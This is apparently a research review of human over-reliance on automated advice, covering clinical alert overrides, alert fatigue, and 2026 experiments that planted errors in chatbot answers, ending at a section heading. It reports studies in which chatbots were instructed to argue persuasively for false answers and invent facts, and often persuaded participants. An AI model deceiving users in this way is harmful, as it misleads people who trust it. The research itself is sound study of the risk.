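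In hospitals, clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions and prescribe the medicine anyway. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined results from earlier studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

This looks like reckless under-reliance, but even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when the problem it looks for is rare. Imagine 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are dangerous. The software catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 5% of the safe ones. It raises 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so 84% of its alerts are false. In general:

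Share of alerts that are true = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of prescriptions that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous ones that the software flags, and f is the share of safe ones that it flags. If only one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, the same software's alerts are true less than 2% of the time. Catching every dangerous prescription would barely help, because the false alerts come from safe prescriptions, which are far more common. If one prescription in 100 is dangerous, raising s from 95% to 100% increases the share of true alerts from 16% to 17%, while cutting f from 5% to 1% increases it to 49%.

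A doctor who overrode exactly the 495 false alerts in the example would have an override rate of 84% and make no mistakes. A doctor with the same override rate who chose which alerts to override at random would let through about 80 of the 95 dangerous prescriptions.

Hospital researchers therefore often ask reviewers to judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Reviewers within the same study agreed closely, so differences between alert types, hospitals and criteria presumably explain most of this spread. O'Sullivan and colleagues similarly found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

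*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in American primary care between 2009 and 2011. The alert system had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of those they saw. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Some of the others involved drug combinations that increased the risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

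*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One pair of blood-thinning drugs accounted for almost half of all alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. Prescribers seem to have been right to override most of these alerts.

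A high share of appropriate overrides does not prove that doctors can tell true alerts from false ones. In the invented example, 84% of the overrides by the doctor who overrides alerts at random would be appropriate, because 84% of the alerts were false. To measure sensitivity, reviewers would also have to judge the alerts that doctors accepted.

### How false alarms affect later responses

Clinicians often blame alert fatigue when people neglect important alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. Many researchers treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue, but a rate that was high from the first day may only mean that the alerts are bad. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a large and lasting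 fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Experiments can show such a change more directly. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while an alert system watched for conflicting traffic. As the researchers made the system give more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and steered better. Ignoring an unreliable alert system therefore had an immediate benefit, which may be why people form the habit so easily.

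Hospital records fit this explanation but can't isolate the cause. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who see enough false alerts can start overriding alerts automatically and miss the true ones too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on body-worn monitors, describes studies in which staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms after experiencing alarm fatigue.

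Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too many alerts to deal with at once, or they may stop responding to a particular alert because they have seen it so often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that Ancker's research found clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose, which supports the first explanation. Removing unimportant alerts would help clinicians who are overloaded, but it would not make them respond to an alert they have already seen too often.

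How often clinicians override an alert can vary with the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts between 2020 and 2024 for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), far below the usual rate for drug-interaction alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only about 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again, though it is unknown whether they were right.

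These records also help to explain why the medical students obeyed most false alerts while practising clinicians override most alerts of any kind. The students were using a new system that they had heard was highly accurate, whereas clinicians have usually seen hundreds of alerts that did not matter. The two groups also differ in medical experience, so the system's track record is only part of the explanation. Still, a long run of false alarms makes people less willing to accept any alert, including a true one. In signal detection terms, it shifts their response criterion without improving their sensitivity.

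### When failures are rare

A system that almost never fails creates the opposite problem, because people who check its outputs rarely find an error. If each check takes 30 seconds, finding an error takes ten minutes on average when one output in 20 is wrong, but more than four hours when one in 500 is wrong.

Researchers often use the term "complacency" for the resulting failure to check. Romeo and Conti note that researchers disagree about whether complacency is distinct from automation bias or largely the same thing.

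A more accurate system can be safer overall even if its users become complacent. Suppose that a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and that its users go from catching 60% of its errors to catching 10%. The number of uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs falls from 40 to nine. But users now catch only one error per 1,000 outputs, compared with 60 before. An organisation that relies on users as a second check has almost lost that check, and may not find out until the system's accuracy drops, for example on an unfamiliar kind of case.

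Getting people to check a recommendation again does not always stop them from following a wrong one. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants opened all the information they needed to expose a wrong recommendation but still followed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Researchers have also tried exposing users to failures during training, with mixed results.

False alarms and complacency can coexist in one system. A doctor who dismisses most alerts may still assume that a prescription is safe if no alert appears. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), who studied a simulated drone task in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that in earlier research false alarms and missed events had unequal effects on how people respond to a system. A single figure for trust in the system would not show this difference.

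### Alarming scores and signals to look harder

Clinicians can check most drug alerts by looking up a fact, but teachers usually can't verify the percentage that AI-detection software gives them. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) had 214 university teachers mark the same Chinese essay about online education. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detector, which put the essay's AI content at either 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers in each group also saw four conventional sentences in the essay shown in red, with a recommendation in the report to review them.

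When the score was 7%, teachers gave the essay an average mark of 73.3 out of 100 without the red sentences and 71.9 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the score was 87%, the average was 60.6 without them and 51.6 with them. Teachers who saw the higher score were also more inclined to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how the essay was written, especially when sentences were highlighted.

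A teacher who believes that software wrote an essay has some reason to mark it down for originality, but not for logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Ratings for structure still fell, from 4.5 out of 7 with the low score and no highlighting to 2.9 with the high score and highlighting. Ratings for originality, language and structure moved so closely together that they may all reflect one general impression. The highlighted sentences were the same in every condition, so the red text added no evidence that AI had written them, but it seems to have given suspicious teachers something to find.

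The experiment does not give an over-reliance rate, because the detector and its scores were invented and there was no correct percentage to accept or reject. Du and colleagues also had no group that marked the essay without a report, so the high score may have lowered marks, the low score may have raised them, or both. They used only one essay, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detector or similar tool. Teachers who had seen such a tool make mistakes might discount it, as clinicians do with familiar alerts.

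The red sentences directed attention to particular places and also implied what was wrong with them. An experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from INSEAD, Wharton and the University of Pennsylvania, separated these two functions. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games with and without AI help. In some games, the AI named the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical and left the player to find the move.

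Players who were told the move played best at that moment, but once the guidance stopped, they made more mistakes on the following moves, took longer and struggled to regain their rhythm. Players who got only a signal to pay attention improved less at the critical moment but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a named move from the attention signal alone, while weaker players got less, presumably because knowing that a good move exists does not help someone who can't find it.

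The chess AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment could not test whether players would have rejected a bad move. It does show a downside of following good advice, which an over-reliance rate would not capture. The attention signal may have worked when Skitka's "Verify" did not because the signal appeared only at moments that mattered, showing players where to focus their effort, whereas "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

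### Applying alert research to chatbots

Some of these findings should carry over to chatbots. People in a simulated cockpit and a simulated clinic followed wrong outputs even after learning that the system was fallible and with contrary evidence in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicts that clinicians who use chatbots will do the same, for example by starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a dangerous fungal infection. As evidence, it cites a study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

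The rates from these experiments do not carry over to chatbots. Skitka's students had always-accurate gauges on the same screen, and the medical students could open a reliable reference with one click. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have to find a trustworthy source first, which makes checking harder. But a paragraph of text contains more clues than a warning light, so some chatbot errors may be easier to doubt than a false alarm.

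Chatbots also give no alert when they make an error. Someone who acts on a chatbot's false sentence makes an error of commission by definition, but the situation resembles an error of omission because nothing marks the sentence as a point where a decision is needed. This resemblance is discouraging because the lesson that reduced commission errors among Skitka's students left their omission errors unchanged. Only an experiment with chatbots could show whether their users respond in the same way.

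A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is like an alarm that is always on. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the same notice appears beside 19 right answers for every wrong one. Alert research gives good reason to expect users to stop noticing it.

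## Experiments that plant errors in chatbot answers

In 2026, three research teams made chatbots give wrong answers to students and members of the public, who had little but their own knowledge to check the answers against.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In one well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification either way. The experiments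 produced 9,593 trials, each consisting of one person's attempt at one puzzle.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14. Shaw and Nave give the loss as 15 in their summary.

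These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Pooled across participants, these rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a response criterion of about −1.1, meaning that participants were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones and were strongly inclined to accept both.

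Press coverage has given both 80% and 73% as the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The 80% comes from the first experiment, and the 73.2% comes from all three combined, including groups that worked under time pressure or for money. In the combined data, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Both acceptance figures exclude trials on which the participant did not consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot and accepted its answer on about 42% of all the trials on which it was set to be wrong.

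The 80% also overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because many participants would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The 14-point loss is an average over all trials, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the trials where it was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they opened it. So in every 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer, the chatbot caused about 27 extra mistakes, and in more than half of the 100 the participant would probably have been wrong without it.

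Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were their own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result. But they counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every successful rejection as offloading. Someone would therefore count as having surrendered even if they had thought of ten cents before the chatbot confirmed it, or had studied the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarizing the research, suggests that AI suppresses the internal signals that normally prompt people to think harder. That may be true, but Shaw and Nave measured answers and confidence, not those signals.

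Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not measurably less confident. Nobody had told them which answers were wrong, so they had no obvious reason to be.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Both findings are correlations, and the second may only mean that people who are good at puzzles notice wrong solutions.

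Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely on the chatbot more. In their second experiment, 485 people attempted seven puzzles, six of them with the chatbot available, and some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

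### What pay and feedback changed

The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people recruited online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no feedback and no pay for accuracy.

| When participants consulted the chatbot | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
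|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Response criterion (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |

Participants rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones. They became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones and only slightly more cautious overall, judging by sensitivity and criterion figures calculated for this report from the pooled rates.

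The likely reason is that they worked harder on the puzzles. On the one puzzle that each participant answered without the chatbot, accuracy was 42.4% in the group without pay or feedback and 64.2% in the group with both. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents can tell whether the chatbot's answer is right. This remedy therefore depends on the user's ability to solve the problem. Paying people to be accurate would help less with a question about an airline's refund rules, unless it made them look the rules up.

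It is also unclear whether the pay or the feedback was responsible, because every participant in the group received both. Participants could not have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was generally good or bad, since its answers were right at random half the time. They could have learned that the chatbot was fallible, or that their own first thoughts were fallible.

Even with pay and feedback, participants accepted most of the wrong answers they consulted. Their accuracy also fell further when the chatbot was set to be wrong, from 64.2% without it to 45.5%, a loss of almost 19 points. The group without pay or feedback lost about 12 points. Across right and wrong answers together, the chatbot raised accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6% in the group without pay or feedback, but made almost no difference in the group with them (64.2% without it and 63.3% with it). Each person did only one puzzle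 without the chatbot, so these comparisons are rough. They suggest that a chatbot that is right half the time helps people who would otherwise make little effort, but does little for people who already try.

### Questions that few people can answer

The main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) was how often people said they didn't know the answer to a question, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 people, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model trained on online text would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always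 wrong.

In the first experiment, participants who could consult the model declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those who could not. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the model. The rates were then 3% with the model and 44% without it. This 41-point gap is the largest of the five and the one people usually quote. The researchers counted "I don't know", blank and nonsensical responses as declining, but counted a hesitant guess as an answer.

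The remaining three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The researchers mentioned these terms once in the third experiment and repeated them with every question in the fourth and fifth. In the fifth, the model's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

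| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no money at stake (fourth experiment) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, repeated reminders of money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic AI, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
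| Automatic AI, repeated reminders of money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, participants with the AI answered an average of 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some participants must have accepted the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, even if only by guessing, because answering questions they would otherwise have skipped could not have lowered the number of right answers.

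The researchers do not report how often participants copied the AI, but the low scores are close to what copying everything would produce. Not all of the 18 stored answers, three for each question, were wrong under the researchers' own scoring rules. One described the turtle in the animated film *Momo* as green, which the rules accept. Another described the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* as white with dark blue trim, and the rules accept "white". Someone who copied every answer would have been right between 6% and 11% of the time, depending on how they worded the uniform's colour.

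Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the third experiment. Without money at stake, participants who could use the AI were about a third as likely to be right as those who could not, yet their average confidence in their answers was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6. The confidence questions may explain why fewer people declined to answer in that experiment, since being asked to rate an answer can encourage a person to give one.

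The researchers predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but the results did not support the second prediction. In the fourth experiment, money raised the rate of declining by nine points without AI and by six points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants had access to the AI, money also made them consult it less often, on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and give more right answers.

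These improvements were small compared with the money participants lost by following the AI. In the final experiment, participants who had money at stake and saw the AI's answer were right on 14% of the questions and wrong on 79%, which works out to a loss of about 6.4 cents per question. Participants without AI lost less than one cent per question, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

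Money probably helped less here than in the puzzle experiment because effort was less useful. Nobody can work out what car Monica drives by thinking about it. Participants could still have noticed that they did not know the answer and that the AI might not know it either, but the results suggest that few did.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

People who cannot judge a particular answer might still learn from experience how far to trust its source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Most of the questions were about physics, probability or logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up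 to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed to invent facts. During the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants it persuaded. All participants in the first two experiments had read a general warning that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

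| Persuaded in the fifth conversation | Adviser previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain answers, with feedback (first experiment) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Least certain answers, no feedback (second experiment) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Most certain right answers, with feedback (third experiment) | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Most certain right answers, no feedback (third experiment) | 38% | not tested | 48% |

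Participants who received feedback, by seeing the correct answer after each conversation, trusted an adviser less after a series of errors. Those without feedback treated good and bad advisers alike, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The third experiment is the most demanding because it used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. An adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded almost half of the participants without feedback to abandon that answer.

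The difference between 67% and 21% shows that people learned, but also that learning can increase over-reliance. The adviser was always wrong in the fifth conversation, so the 67% is an over-reliance rate. Participants who had seen proof that the adviser was right four times were much more likely to accept its first error (67%) than participants who had spoken to an equally good adviser without feedback (38%). Jones and colleagues do not report a test of this comparison, but a gap of 29 points between groups of around 50 people is probably not due to chance. The feedback had also shown these participants that they had been confidently wrong on two of the earlier questions, so they may have come to trust themselves less as well as the adviser more.

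Participants learned how much to trust the adviser in general, but they did not become better at recognising a false argument. In the first experiment, the adviser's final answer was right for about half of the participants and wrong for the rest. It persuaded 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, the feedback shifted participants' response criterion according to the adviser's record, while their sensitivity within that final conversation was about zero. The pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment had a different effect, perhaps because the chatbot's record there did not predict whether its next answer would be right, so participants had to examine the puzzle itself.

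People could detect some false arguments about subjects they felt sure about. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage when a participant was 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 points when the participant was 90% confident. This advantage appeared only in conversations. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer, and they followed true and false hints about equally often. A conversation gives a false claim more chances to persuade, but it may also expose the claim's weaknesses.

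Detecting a false argument did not make participants suspicious of its source. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when advisers disagreed with participants who received no feedback, the advisers persuaded them 81% of the time if arguing for a true answer and 48% if arguing for a false one. Yet participants who had resisted some false claims were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. They seem to have treated each disagreement separately, or to have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

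Participants could also recognise an unreliable adviser and follow it anyway. In the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7, but it persuaded 61% of them in the last conversation. They were unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

### Human advisers

People also follow bad advice from each other, so high acceptance of wrong answers might have nothing to do with AI. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. They recruited the advisers online, like the other participants, and told them which answer to defend. The 263 participants who received advice knew only that they were talking to "an advisor", and all saw the correct answer after each conversation.

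Participants ended up agreeing with the adviser in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with humans, including those in which the adviser supported what the participant already believed. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and human advisers persuaded 50%.

A good record helped only the AI. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost through errors instead of building up. Another of their comparisons suggests that trust can also build up. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants at the start, but mostly in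 conversations where it argued for the truth, which is easier. Among participants who had not yet seen any record and whose adviser was as likely to be right as wrong, it persuaded 74%, so a perfect record appears to have increased its influence.

In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when their advice was right and 33% when it was wrong. GPT-5 persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Participants seem to have distinguished true from false advice better when it came from a person, but this difference could be due to chance.

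This is weak evidence that people defer to AI because it is AI, since participants may simply have found GPT-5's arguments better. The human advisers were amateurs who had answered the same questions poorly, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they had to defend a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. Human advisers were least persuasive when they had to defend a false answer to a question they had got right, which suggests that many people are bad at arguing for something they don't believe. A language model with the right instructions doesn't have this difficulty, so a listener who relies on signs of discomfort to detect falsehoods won't find them.

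### How rarely experiments give feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that experiments without feedback may be too pessimistic if people can learn to distrust a bad adviser only when they see the correct answers. They re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

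Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers in at least some conditions, and only three of those ten reported how people's use of the AI changed during the study. None randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Another review had found feedback in only six of 124 studies of decisions made with AI.

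Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without feedback, measuring how much better the person and AI performed together than whichever of them did better alone. The estimate was 0.12 standard deviations with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both were compatible with zero, and the estimated difference was uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

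This evidence for feedback is tentative. Studies that give feedback may differ from the others in many ways, such as task difficulty or AI quality. The evidence also concerns overall performance, so it doesn't show whether people caught more wrong answers. Jones and colleagues' third experiment assigned feedback at random, so it gives firmer evidence that feedback changes whom people trust.

Experiments without feedback may still be realistic. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon learns whether it works, but someone who asks for the causes of a historical event may never find out that the answer was wrong. Someone who takes career advice will not know for years whether it was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Jones and colleagues argue that prompt and clear feedback may be the exception in ordinary use.

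### Whether it is reasonable to trust the chatbot

A natural objection to all three studies is that the participants behaved sensibly. Chatbots are usually right, the participants did not know that the researchers had tampered with these ones, and checking everything would waste time. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that surrender "is not inherently irrational". In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw told Dolan (2026) that the key issue is calibration, or knowing when AI is helping people think and when it is thinking for them.

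The study's figures support the objection. In the first experiment, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If participants had used the chatbot in the same way, access to it would therefore have improved their scores as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. A participant who expected it to be far more accurate than that had good reason to open the chat.

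Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out the objection, because following an AI that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants had no feedback and, unlike the researchers, could not have known that these six questions were unusual. If a participant believed that the AI was right three times out of four, answering was a sensible bet even with ten cents at stake.

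It can even be reasonable to follow a chatbot against a strong belief of one's own. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that an adviser is right with probability r and a person with probability q, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree:

Probability that the adviser is right = r(1 − q) ÷ [r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q]

When an adviser that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a person who really is right 95% of the time, the formula gives the adviser a 32% chance of being right, so the person should keep their answer. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. If the person is right only 55% of the time, the adviser's chance of being right rises to 88%. A participant who understood how unreliable their certainty was would have been right to defer to a good adviser, although the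 adviser in the last conversation of the third experiment was always wrong.

The objection is weaker for participants who had reason to doubt the adviser. Most participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment still adopted the adviser's answer after seeing it fail four times out of four, even though on average they rated it as unreliable. Some could defend this by giving more weight to years of good experience with chatbots than to four bad conversations, but only if they thought the adviser was reliable, which does not fit with the low ratings.

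In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had pay and feedback, so many of those without either could presumably have caught more errors than they did. It may have been reasonable of them not to try, since nothing depended on the result. Not trying would be much less reasonable for a lawyer checking citations, and an experiment in which mistakes cost nothing, or only a few cents, cannot show whether people make the effort when the stakes are high.

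Even where trust is reasonable, a remedy could still help by showing people which answers deserve a second look.

### What planted errors leave open

These experiments measure how often people accept a chatbot's errors. Estimating how often chatbots mislead people also requires knowing how often chatbots are wrong. If a chatbot errs on 2% of a user's questions and the user accepts 80% of the errors, 1.6% of its answers mislead the user. If it errs on 20%, the figure is 16%. This calculation assumes that people accept errors equally often at both error rates, which research on alerts gives reason to doubt.

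The researchers also chose errors that were unusually hard to catch. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answer that many people would have thought of themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that hardly anyone remembers. Jones and colleagues told their AI to defend false answers, and when it did, it made false statements in 94% of the conversations. In ordinary use, a chatbot's mistake may contradict the rest of its answer, or the chatbot may withdraw the mistake when the user objects. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in even when told not to, mostly on a few questions whose false answers were hard to defend. GPT-5 never gave in during the fourth experiment.

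Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three were wrong about Monica's car but often right about the rest. As models improve, their remaining errors will tend to concern harder or more obscure topics, and users may find these errors even more difficult to recognise. Users will also have seen more right answers, which may make them check less. None of the three studies measured either effect. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether people would be as unwilling to say "I don't know" when using an AI that is usually right.

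How a chatbot's answer reaches the user may also matter. Shaw told Dolan that showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to ask for one. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" whether they were shown an answer or could choose to ask for one. But an acceptance rate among people who chose to ask is weak evidence about people who would not have asked. In Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments, participants who used the chatbot no more than once did about as well whether it was set to give right or wrong answers.

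Finally, participants in these experiments had little opportunity to check the answers. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere. The results therefore concern whether people reject a wrong answer using what they already know or can work out. A user at home can search for a picture of Monica's car, but these experiments did not measure how often people do so.

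## Randomised tests of warnings

In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, everyone read that the adviser might sometimes be wrong, and most people still followed its false answers. Those experiments can't show whether the warning helped, because they had no comparison group without it. To find out, researchers have to show a warning to a randomly chosen group and not to the others.

Randomised trials of warnings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different outcomes and some of the estimates are very imprecise. One 2026 paper has "warnings fail" in its title, while another from that year reports that a short warning cut the errors people copied from an AI by about two-fifths.

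### The standard chatbot disclaimer

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then change their diagnosis. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent line that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

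The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. A student who switched was therefore not accepting a plainly wrong answer, and a student who heeded the warning and reread the case would have found no error in the advice. The trial measured how readily students take advice rather than over-reliance.

Few students in either group took the advice. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on how people use advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already near a "behavioural floor", too low for a warning to reduce it further. The two-stage design may also have made the students stick to their first diagnosis.

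The result is also imprecise. Warned students had 1.09 times the odds of switching that unwarned students had (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). With 15.3% of unwarned students switching, that interval corresponds to rates of about 8% to 32% among warned students, so the warning could halve switching or double it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned and 51% of the unwarned explained why they disagreed with the AI. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the warning made students think a little more without changing their decisions.

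The same two-sentence disclaimer also failed in a trial that gave stronger evidence of no effect. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either this article or an unrelated one, then rated their agreement with statements about the theory. Those who read the misleading article agreed more with the theory, whether they believed ChatGPT or a human had written it. Showing the disclaimer after the article made no measurable difference to their agreement or trust in AI. The data on agreement were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

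Another group in the experiment read a longer, 174-word warning before the article, which explained that AI systems learn from biased human writing and can produce false claims. This warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not measurably change how much the article influenced them. Spearing and colleagues suspect that the warning made readers doubtful, but that they did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the article's arguments.

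### Warnings in an easy visual task

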